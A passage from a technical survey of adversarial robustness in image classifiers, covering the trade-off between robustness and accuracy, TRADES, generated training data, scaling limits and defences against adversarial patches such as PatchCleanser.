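| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Reduced ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for any classes separated in this way. This classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. On CIFAR-10, a photograph of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 54 steps out of 255 from every other class. After a perturbation of 8 steps, it is at most 8 from the cats and at least 46 from the others, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

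This classifier needs every image that could ever belong to each class. With only a training set, it becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which may do badly on new images. Even two photographs of the same cat could easily differ by 54 steps at some colour value, so a new photograph that is far from every dog in the training set isn't necessarily a cat.

A finite sample can look well separated even when the underlying classes overlap. This weakens Yang and colleagues' objection that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' task overlap, while real classes don't. Suppose someone drew 50,000 examples from that task, which has 10,000 weak features. Any two examples with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is 50 times the 0.06 by which the attacker can change each feature. The sample would easily pass the separation test, yet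 the theorem would still rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on new examples.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the full distributions, and that close pairs may exist but be too rare to appear. Their result shows that the benchmark images themselves don't force a trade-off, since some function labels all of them correctly and robustly. It is much weaker evidence about new photographs. For those, the best evidence that a robust classifier exists is still that people can recognize what is in them.

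### Robust learning can need more data

A robust classifier may exist but be hard to learn from the available images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied two classes that form round clouds of points with opposite centres. They set the noise so that a single labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner uses the example's feature values as weights, reversing their signs if its label is −1.

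For example, suppose images have 10,000 features whose averages are +1 or −1, with noise of standard deviation 6, and an attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. A classifier learned from one example gives about 43% of the features a weight with the wrong sign. These errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds up the features of a clean image, so it classifies about 99.7% of clean images correctly. But the damage from an ℓ∞ attack depends on the total size of the weights, which is almost five times larger than it would be without noise, so robust accuracy is about 28%. Averaging four examples raises robust accuracy to about 97%, and averaging ten raises it above 99.9%.

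Schmidt and colleagues show that the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d, where d is the number of features, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy. With 100 times as many features, a robust learner needs about ten times as many examples.

No learning method can do much better. After a few examples, the learner has only a rough estimate of the two centres. If every entry of that estimate is smaller than ε, an attacker can subtract it from images of one class and add it to images of the other. As far as the learner can tell, both classes then have the same centre, so it can only guess. More examples make the estimate larger and more certain, until changes of at most ε can no longer cancel it.

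The result depends on the kind of data. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, rounding undoes the attack, and one example is again enough. A similar step greatly reduced the data a network needed for robustness on MNIST's nearly black-and-white digits but made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

Real networks show a large gap in accuracy between training images and new ones. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under PGD, but only 43.5% of the test images. Its clean accuracy was 99.84% on training images and 83.51% on test images, while an ordinary network scored 100% and 93.81%. The loss of clean accuracy therefore appears almost entirely on new images. That fits an explanation based on limited data, but it doesn't rule out Tsipras and colleagues' explanation, because a large network could memorize a well-separated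 sample from their task and then fail on new examples.

Schmidt and colleagues' theory explains low robust accuracy better than it explains lost clean accuracy. In their model, the learner reaches nearly perfect clean accuracy after one example, and more examples only improve it.

### When correct extra data makes predictions worse

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show how robust training can reduce clean accuracy even when the best possible predictor is perfectly accurate and robust. Adversarial training in effect adds correctly labelled data, but even this can lower clean accuracy when there are few training examples.

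Their simplest example predicts a number from a weighted sum of three inputs. Suppose the true weights are 1, 0 and 2:

1. The training set has one example, with inputs (0, 0, 1) and the correct answer 2. Many sets of weights fit it. The learner picks the smallest, which is (0, 0, 2), so its only mistake is in the first weight.
2. Someone adds the inputs (1, 1, 0) with the correct answer 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 2).
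3. The error in the first weight has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second has risen from 0 to 0.5.

If the second input has a variance of 10 in the test data and the first has a variance of 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. A third example with inputs (1, −1, 0) would determine all the weights exactly and reduce the error to zero. The harm comes from having too little data to determine every weight and from favoring small weights in a way that doesn't match which inputs matter most.

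Training on perturbed copies of an image may teach a network fine local detail at the expense of the broader pattern. Something similar can happen when fitting a curve to a few points on a staircase. A straight line through the points captures the overall trend. Adding neighbouring points at the same height forces the curve to be flat near each original point, and it can then end up far from the staircase elsewhere.

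If this explanation is right, more data should shrink the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. They also added 500,000 unlabelled photographs, which an ordinary network labelled first. Clean accuracy after adversarial training rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network given the same photographs reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so the gap fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points.

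Tsipras and colleagues seem to report the opposite trend. With very few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, but it began to reduce accuracy as the training set grew. Both findings can be true. Raghunathan and colleagues describe theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which the accuracy gap for a weak attacker first grows with more data, then shrinks and finally disappears, but never disappears if the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer. CIFAR-10 has too few images to show which of these would happen as the training set grew further.

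Whether robustness reduces accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts of the image. Its accuracy under these changes rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and its clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robustness to rotation did not reduce clean accuracy here, perhaps because photographs of the same kind of object already vary in angle and position.

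### Classifiers that are too simple

More data can't help if the classifier is too simple to represent the robust answer. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which every pixel is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. With 40,000 pixels, their sum averages 800 in the label's direction, with a standard deviation of 200, so the sign of the sum almost always matches the label. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can move the sum by 20,000. Every linear classifier is vulnerable on this task, and those that use more pixels are more accurate but easier to attack. A classifier that first rounds each pixel to +1 or −1 is unaffected, because a change of 0.5 can't flip a pixel's sign.

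Nakkiran constructs a task where a robust classifier has to be far more complex than an ordinary one. One part of each input faintly encodes the correct answer, and the rest encodes a problem that takes exponential time to solve. An ordinary classifier can read the answer directly, but an attacker can erase it with a small perturbation, so a robust classifier has to solve the problem.

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar argument against Yang and colleagues. A robust classifier exists for any well-separated classes, but a network of practical size may not be able to represent it. A network needs at most roughly as many weights as the training set has pixel values to be robust on the training images alone. For CIFAR-10, that is about 150 million, ignoring constants and smaller factors. But it may need a number of weights that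 grows exponentially with the number of pixel values per image to be robust on new images, even when a straight boundary separates the classes.

These worst-case results prove that some tasks are this hard, but classifying photographs may not be one of them. Li and colleagues show that if images lie near a surface with only k dimensions, the required network size grows exponentially with k rather than with all 3,072 dimensions, and k may be far smaller. People also classify everyday photographs robustly with brains of finite size, so an exponentially large network probably isn't necessary.

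### How far the best boundary has to move

If model size were no limit at all, how much would robustness cost? Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, answer a geometric version of this question for two classes. Their classifier can be any region of the input space, however complicated. They compare the region that gives the best clean accuracy with the region that gives the best robust accuracy, and bound the distance between the two:

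- at most C√ε if the boundary of the best clean region may have corners
- at most Cε if that boundary is smooth

C is a constant that depends on the data but not on ε. Dividing the perturbation budget ε by four reduces the bound to a half for a boundary with corners and to a quarter for a smooth one. Corners reduce accuracy more because, as earlier work had shown, adversarial training acts like ordinary training with a penalty on the length of the boundary, and cutting a corner shortens the boundary.

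A one-dimensional case shows why the boundary moves. Suppose dogs and cats are equally common at 0. To the right, dogs become rarer at a rate of 1 and cats become more common at a rate of 2, so the best clean boundary is at 0. With a boundary at b, an attacker can fool the classifier on every cat left of b + ε and every dog right of b − ε. The number of errors is lowest where these two densities match:

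1 + 2(b + ε) = 1 − (b − ε), so b = −ε/3

The boundary moves by a third of the perturbation budget ε. The clean error rises by only ε²/6, because dogs and cats are almost equally common in the strip between the old and new boundaries.

Morris and colleagues bound how far the decision boundary moves, not the share of test images a classifier gets wrong. They attribute earlier trade-offs to simple classifiers and say Tsipras and colleagues' example concerns linear ones. That description fits Nakkiran's first example, but Tsipras and colleagues' theorem covers every classifier. The results don't contradict each other, because Morris and colleagues' bound applies to fixed data as ε shrinks. The constant C in the bound can be large, and for smooth boundaries it can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Nobody has estimated C for photographs, so the bound may permit a large loss of accuracy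 at ε = 8/255.

Morris and colleagues also prove a finite-data version, which requires at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits, ignoring constants. The theorem therefore supports the view that the accuracy loss can be small in principle, but it can't explain the losses of networks trained on 50,000 images.

### Which losses could disappear

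If a permitted perturbation can make images of two classes indistinguishable, any classifier will lose some accuracy. This probably affects few CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, since people can still recognize the perturbed images, but nobody has counted the affected ones. The best ordinary network may also classify some of the hardest clean images correctly only by using faint patterns that an attacker could erase.

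Limited data accounts for a good part of the rest, since the extra photographs removed 3.3 of the 7.9 points in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiment. The effect of model size is harder to isolate. Current networks are already large enough to fit almost all their training images under attack, but a larger one might still learn patterns that work better on new images.

Better training can recover some accuracy without new data. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and its robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.4. Dropout also helped most versions of TRADES that they tested. However, training may have limits. Nakkiran cites work by Bubeck and colleagues on a task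 where a robust classifier exists but no efficient method can learn it, under standard assumptions from cryptography.

A much larger set of labelled photographs from the same source as CIFAR-10 would help distinguish these explanations. If the loss comes from limited data, the accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training should keep shrinking towards zero as the training set grows. If photographs resemble Tsipras and colleagues' task, the gap should level off above zero.

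## Ways to reduce the accuracy cost

If too little data and imperfect training cause part of the accuracy loss, researchers should be able to recover that part. Some methods raise clean and robust accuracy together. Others only let a developer choose how much of one to trade for the other.

### TRADES: choosing a point on the trade-off

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error into two parts:

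robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The ordinary error is the share of clean images the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of clean images it gets right but that are close enough to a decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to change the predicted label. If a classifier gets 10 of 100 images wrong and an attacker can change its prediction on 40 of the other 90, its ordinary error is 10%, its boundary error is 40%, and its robust error is the sum, 50%.

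Reducing a classifier's ordinary error can increase its robust error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of points on a line where the correct label switches between two classes every ε. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no ordinary error, but an attacker can always push a point into the next segment, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is only 50%.

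Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ L(f(x), y) + β · maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) stands for the classifier's probabilities for all the classes, and θ for its weights. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attacker can move the probabilities away from those for the clean image, whatever the correct label is. A larger β pushes the decision boundary further from the training images but gives less weight to labelling them correctly. (Zhang and colleagues write β as 1/λ.)

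The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β grows, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 3.5 points but raises robust accuracy by only 2.4.

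On a larger network, TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model. Some of that advantage may come from training details, since Rice and colleagues later got plain adversarial training to match TRADES just by stopping it early.

In a more recent comparison using AutoAttack, TRADES mostly exchanged clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training and with TRADES (β = 6), and kept the best checkpoint of each. Plain adversarial training reached 82.92% clean and 46.74% robust accuracy, while TRADES reached 79.67% and 47.62%. On a WideResNet-28-10, TRADES lost 2.1 points of clean accuracy and gained 0.9 points of robust accuracy.

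TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. The organizers attacked each defence with the five best entries from the attack track, which could use only the labels that defence returned.

TRADES needs about as much computation as other adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that one TRADES step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step.

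### Unlabelled photographs

The second term in TRADES doesn't contain the label y, so it can use unlabelled photographs. CIFAR-10 is convenient for testing this because its creators drew it from a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes using a trained network to pick 500,000 more images from that collection, the 50,000 likeliest for each class. Adding them to the training set raised robust accuracy by 7 points over TRADES. The same photographs raised an ordinary network's clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

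This fits Schmidt and colleagues' theorem that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, though those examples may not need labels. For the two-cloud task in that theorem, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proves that one labelled example is enough for 99% robust accuracy if the learner also has enough unlabelled ones. The number of unlabelled examples needed grows as ε²√d, about as fast as the number of labelled ones in Schmidt and colleagues' theorem.

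Both papers predate AutoAttack, but outside photographs also helped later networks that were tested with it. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier results for WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10. One network trained without extra data had 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.14% under AutoAttack, while the best one trained with outside data had 92.23% and 66.58%. The training recipes differ too, so the extra data may not account for the whole gain. Most datasets also don't come with a larger collection of similar photographs.

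### Images made by a diffusion model

Wang, Pang and colleagues replaced the outside photographs with images from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training images. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in steps. This one generates each picture for a chosen class, so its label is already known. The team then trained WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES, using four generated images for every real one.

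| Generated images | Passes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 84.41% | 54.57% |
| None | 800 | 83.60% | 53.13% |
| 20 million | 400 | 91.27% | 63.69% |
| 20 million | 800 | 92.08% | 65.66% |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 92.58% | 67.31% |

(Each row is for the pass with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. A pass always covers 50,000 images, so its length doesn't depend on how many images are available.)

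Both numbers rose by about 7 to 13 points. Ordinary networks of this design score between 94.8% and 96.0%, so the accuracy cost fell from more than 10 points to between 2 and 4. The cost would be somewhat larger if the ordinary networks were also trained on the generated images.

Generated images help so much partly because they stop robust overfitting, even though the generator saw no photographs beyond the classifier's own training set. Without them, robust accuracy peaked after 86 training passes and had fallen by almost 10 points by the 400th. By then, the network was nearly 60 points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images. With 20 million generated images, robust accuracy was still improving slightly after 2,000 passes.

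The quality of the generated images also matters. When the generator took only 5 steps per image instead of 20, the images were noticeably further from real ones by a standard statistical measure, and robust accuracy fell from 63.35% to 57.78%. Training with these poorer images still worked better than training without generated images.

Generated images can't fully replace new photographs. On TinyImageNet, a generator trained on the dataset's own images raised clean accuracy from 51.56% to 53.62% and robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. With a generator trained on all of ImageNet, from which TinyImageNet is taken, clean accuracy was 65.19% and robust accuracy was 31.30%. Most of that gain presumably came from the extra photographs the second generator was trained on.

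Generated images also make the choice of β less important. With a million of them, raising β from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 1.0 point. Raising β further to 8 lowered both.

Wang, Pang and colleagues emphasize that generated images add no training time per pass. But the network trained without generated images peaked after 86 passes, and the best one trained with them took 2,400, or 28 times as many. They used four A100 graphics processors for this network and eight for the larger WideResNet-70-16, which reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. They tested with AutoAttack and report no attack designed for these networks. The lack of a tailored attack matters less here than for most defences, because the networks contain no unusual step that might hide gradients.

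### How far more data and larger networks can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked what would happen if developers kept scaling up this approach. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the loss on test images. For N weights and D images as good as real ones, it is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

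Doubling the number of weights shrinks the first term by about 15%, and doubling the number of images does the same to the second. The 0.48 remains however large N and D become. A second fit converts the loss into accuracy under PGD:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

The predicted ceiling on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is about 90%, which corresponds to a loss of 0.48. Images from the generators Bartoldson and colleagues used aren't quite as good as real ones, which raises this limiting loss to about 0.56 and lowers the ceiling to about 84%.

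According to the formula, the 2023 record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a network with 79 million weights on more images. Its robust accuracy was 71.59%, 0.9 points higher than the record holder's, and its clean accuracy was 93.11%, 0.1 points lower. With more computation, they trained WideResNet-94-16, the leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 network, which has 73.71% robust accuracy.

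That network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Matching human performance, about 90% by the study's estimate, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. Better training methods or network designs could change the formula, since the study covered only one family of networks and one training method.

The ceiling is less certain than the slow progress towards it, because it comes from extending a curve almost a billion times beyond the largest training run. Another formula that fits the data has a constant of 0.52, which would put the ceiling at about 87%.

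### Attacked images that mislead people too

A ceiling below 100% might be a flaw in the formula, so Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals. On average, they labelled about 64% of the attacked versions correctly. Assuming they would have labelled every other attacked image correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

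The team judged 727 of the images "invalid" because too few of the four test-takers (three people and GPT-4) could recognize the original class. In 39% of these, most people gave the same wrong label as the network. For example, one attacked image of a horse no longer looked like a horse. Attacks on robust networks tend to add recognizable parts of another class, and here they did so even within the 8/255 limit.

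For roughly 7% of the test images, changes allowed by the budget alter the correct label, contrary to the assumption behind the budget. Excluding these invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore explain part of the network's shortfall, but it still makes many errors that people don't.

The human score could match the ceiling partly by luck. All three people worked on the study, and they misclassified more than a tenth of the original images, which are tiny and often unclear. On the other hand, the attack was aimed at the network, and one aimed at people might mislead them more often.

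### Combining a robust network with an ordinary one

MixedNUTS, by Bai and colleagues, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. A simple weighted average shows why this can help. Suppose the combined probability of each class is 60% of the robust network's probability plus 40% of the ordinary network's.

Suppose a classifier averages the probabilities from a robust network and an ordinary one, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. On a clean photograph of a cat, the robust network might give "cat" 40% and "dog" 60%. If the ordinary network gives "cat" 100%, the average for "cat" is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 100 = 64%, which corrects the robust network's mistake. Under attack, the ordinary network may give "dog" 100%. The combined classifier then still chooses "cat" if the robust network gives it 90% (0.6 × 90 = 54%), but not if the robust network gives it 70% (0.6 × 70 = 42%).

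The mixture therefore works best if the robust network has high confidence in its correct predictions and low confidence in its wrong ones. Croce and colleagues found that robust networks tend to be underconfident, so simple averaging would lose some of their robustness.

Bunzel reports that MixedNUTS loses the least clean accuracy of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in VanillaBench. Its clean accuracy is about 95.2%, which is 4.3 points below the best ordinary model and higher than that of any network trained on generated images. However, both of its networks have to run on every image. Evaluators also have to attack the two networks together, because a perturbation that fools only one may not change the final label.

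### Steps added after training

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features by replacing values close to a feature's average with that average. For example, if a feature averages 2.0 and the cut-off is 0.3, every value from 1.7 to 2.3 becomes 2.0. A perturbation that moves the feature from 2.0 to 2.2 then has no effect on later layers, while the large differences that separate a cat from a truck still reach them.

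MeanSparse barely lowers clean accuracy, from 93.68% to 93.6% on WideResNet-94-16. But its gain in robust accuracy under AutoAttack disappeared under the adaptive attack, probably because the flat stretch around each average has a gradient of zero. On this evidence, MeanSparse improves neither clean nor robust accuracy.

Wang proposes another addition to a trained network, a distance-based layer. Its typical example of each class blends a stored average with an average over the current batch, grouped by the network's own first guesses. A tiny change to an image can flip a guess and shift the averages abruptly, so standard gradient attacks fail. Wang reports that the layer makes existing robust networks more robust after brief retraining of the classifier alone, including against AutoAttack run through several substitute models. This is a better test than AutoAttack alone, but an attacker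 may still find a better substitute.

### Starting from a pretrained network

Large networks pretrained on ImageNet are very accurate, and fine-tuning them on attacked images takes much less computation than training on millions of generated images. Wang and colleagues use a sparse fine-tuning method that updates about 5% of the weights, and they also report results for updating all of them. Their perturbation budget is 8/255.

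| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, robust | AutoAttack, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 94.49% | 83.09% | 40.53% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 87.26% | 72.00% | 35.92% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 86.10% | 64.14% | 22.58% |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 80.94% | 58.82% | 14.92% |

Clean accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points, so starting from an accurate network is not enough to preserve its accuracy. But the runs lasted only 40 passes through the training data, and none used generated images. Fine-tuning ViT-B on CIFAR-10 took about five hours on a single consumer graphics card.

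Sparse fine-tuning usually lowers clean accuracy further. On Swin-B, it gave 67.37% clean and 33.20% robust accuracy, both lower than with full training. The best result came from combining it with TRADES on ViT-B, which gave 87.00% clean accuracy and 41.04% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.04% and 41.16% for full training with plain PGD. But most of the improvement in clean accuracy came from TRADES, since full training with TRADES reached 86.24% clean accuracy and 41.38% under AutoAttack.

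On ImageNet, the ten most robust models in VanillaBench have an average clean accuracy of 77.94%. That is 13.1 percentage points below the best ordinary model, but only 4.6 points below the median ordinary model trained without extra data. The highest clean accuracy of any robust model in VanillaBench is 81.48%.

### Attacking difficult images less

*Robust Alignment* starts from images that the network only barely classifies correctly, which Wang, Ye and colleagues call boundary samples. They find them by attacking each training image with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual one, and checking whether the predicted label changes.

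When the researchers reduced the perturbations on these images during training, the network's robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitable reduction raised its clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the other images made the network much less robust. They concluded that fully perturbing boundary samples complicates the decision boundary for little benefit. Training on strong attacks is still useful, because most of the robustness comes from images the network can learn to protect.

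Their method therefore attacks boundary samples with only a tenth of the budget. It also makes two randomly cropped or flipped copies of an image, attacks both and blends the results. A second loss term trains the network to match its prediction for this blend to the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies. This encourages the network's output to change gradually as an image changes.

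| Network and dataset | Plain: clean | Plain: AutoAttack | New method: clean | New method: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.92% | 46.74% | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.49% | 50.96% | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.56% | 25.02% | 58.53% | 25.65% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 59.95% | 27.27% | 59.89% | 27.81% |

Most of these figures improved, but some of the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. Cons-AT, an older method that also compares two altered copies, had already reached 83.42% and 47.72% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so the new ideas add only 0.3 and 0.2 points. Attacking two copies of every image roughly doubles the computation spent on attacks during training. Wang, Ye and colleagues report no attack designed against their method, though it changes only how the network trains.

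An ordinary ResNet-18 scores 93.02% on CIFAR-10, according to VanillaBench. Against that baseline, the method in *Robust Alignment* reduces the accuracy cost from 10.1 points to 9.3. Generated images produced a much larger reduction on WideResNet-28-10. The two approaches could in principle be combined, but the experiments in *Robust Alignment* used no extra data.

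## Defences against patches and stickers

Training on faint changes to the whole image does little against stickers, and sometimes it makes a network easier to fool.

### Why whole-image training carries over badly

The two dog-and-cat classifiers from the comparison of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks show how this can happen. Training against small ℓ∞ changes favours the classifier with ten weights of size 1 over the one with 3,072 weights of size 0.01. But a sticker can change a pixel value by half the range. If it covers two of the ten important values, the dog's score drops from 0.5 to −0.5 and the label changes. The sticker would have to cover more than 100 values to change the label given by the classifier with 3,072 weights.

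Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested this on real networks by digitally simulating two well-known attacks, with full access to each network. They used the eyeglass-frame attack against a network that recognizes ten people, and the 2018 stop-sign sticker attack on 40 photographs of stop signs.

The best network trained on whole-image PGD examples had an accuracy below 40% against the glasses. Its accuracy on clean faces was below 70%, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary network.

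Whole-image training made the sign networks much more resistant to the attack they trained on, raising accuracy on road signs from 24.7% to 86.8% when PGD changed every pixel value by up to 8/255. With stickers on the stop signs, it raised accuracy only from 25% to 42.5%. Wu and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to the mismatch between the two kinds of attack.

With an adversarial patch covering 5% of a face picture, the ordinary network scored 80.7% and a network with whole-image training only 48.3%. On road signs, however, whole-image training raised accuracy under a patch of that size from 75.9% to 86.9%.

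### Training on the worst rectangle

Wu and colleagues' remedy is adversarial training with a different attack:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the training image to find the position where it raises the loss most.
2. Fix the rectangle there and run PGD on the pixels inside it, with a very large budget.
3. Train the network on the result, with the correct label.

The grey square used for road signs was 7 by 7 pixels, about 5% of the image. A faster version of the search uses the pixel gradient to pick ten promising positions and tries the square only there.

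| Training | All signs, no attack | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 25% |
| Whole-image PGD | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Random noise, with a vote over noisy copies | 98.2% | 62.5% |
| Worst rectangle, full search | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Worst rectangle, ten positions | 95.8% | 84% |

The full search lowers clean accuracy by 6.2 points, and the faster version lowers it by 2.9. The 90.5% figure is the best result from four settings, and the other three gave between 79% and 88.5% on the same 40 signs.

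On faces, the defence barely reduced accuracy on clean images, which was 98.7%, and it resisted the glasses far better than whole-image training did. When a patch covered 10% of the picture, the defence raised accuracy from 41.2% to 97.8%. Accuracy was still 81.2% when the patch covered 20% of the picture, twice the size of the rectangle used in training, but fell to 24.2% at 25%.

This protection doesn't extend to faint changes. PGD with a budget of 8/255 still reduced the face networks' accuracy to zero.

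### Patches that move

In the stop-sign test, the stickers stayed where the 2018 researchers had put them, so the attacker couldn't look for each network's weak spots. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, let the attacker move the patch. After each PGD step, the attack tries shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps the shift that raises the loss most. The patch is 8 by 8 pixels, which is 6.25% of the image's area, and must stay off the central 10 by 10 pixels to avoid covering the object.

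Half the images in each training batch were clean. The table gives accuracy against the moving-patch attack on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs.

| Patches in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.2% |
| Random noise | 90.9% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 20.1% |
| Adversarial, one fixed position | 89.9% | 14.9% | 97.9% | 6.1% |
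| Adversarial, random positions | 90.9% | 36.7% | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| Adversarial, moving | 91.2% | 54.9% | 97.3% | 89.4% |

Clean accuracy did not fall, whereas training against faint changes on CIFAR-10 usually lowers it by several points. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are so different from clean ones that learning them doesn't affect how the model classifies clean images. Keeping the patch off the centre probably helps too, since they saw accuracy drop significantly when the patch could go there, and Wu and colleagues' rectangles could cover the middle of a sign.

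Moving the patch during training isn't always the best use of computing time, because trying four directions takes about five times as much computation per step. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on randomly placed patches with twice as many PGD steps reached 64.3% accuracy under the moving attack, with less than half the computation. On GTSRB, moving the patches still worked better.

Measured robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. The CIFAR-10 network trained on moving patches seemed to have 75.6% robust accuracy under an attack with 50 steps and three random starts, but only 54.9% under a longer one. An even longer attack might lower the figure again.

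### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

For some images, a certified defence can prove that no patch up to a stated size will change the classifier's label, whatever the patch shows and wherever it sits. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which this proof succeeds, so it is a lower bound on accuracy under any such attack.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, get such a proof by hiding parts of the image. They choose a set of masks so that at least one of them completely covers any permitted patch. The defence then works like this:

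1. Apply each mask on its own and classify the result. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority, and add every mask in the set as a second mask. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no minority label passes, return the majority label.

Suppose the image is a row of nine pixels showing a stop sign, and the attacker's patch covers pixels 4 and 5. Four three-pixel masks are enough to cover any two-pixel patch.

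| First mask | Hidden pixels | Label | Labels after adding A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | Speed limit | Majority label, no check |
| B | 3–5 | Stop | Stop, stop, stop, stop |
| C | 5–7 | Yield | Yield, stop, yield, yield |
| D | 7–9 | Speed limit | Majority label, no check |

The defence rejects "yield" because adding mask B hides the patch and changes the prediction back to "stop". It returns "stop" because that label passes every check, even though only one of the four masks produced it.

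The proof's only condition is that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The mask that covers the patch then always gives the right label, so the first round can't agree on a wrong one. In the second round, a wrong minority label fails when that same mask is added, but if the right label is in the minority, it always passes. Anyone with a labelled clean image can check the condition without simulating an attack. PatchCleanser's usual 36 masks give 666 combinations to check, including each mask on its own.

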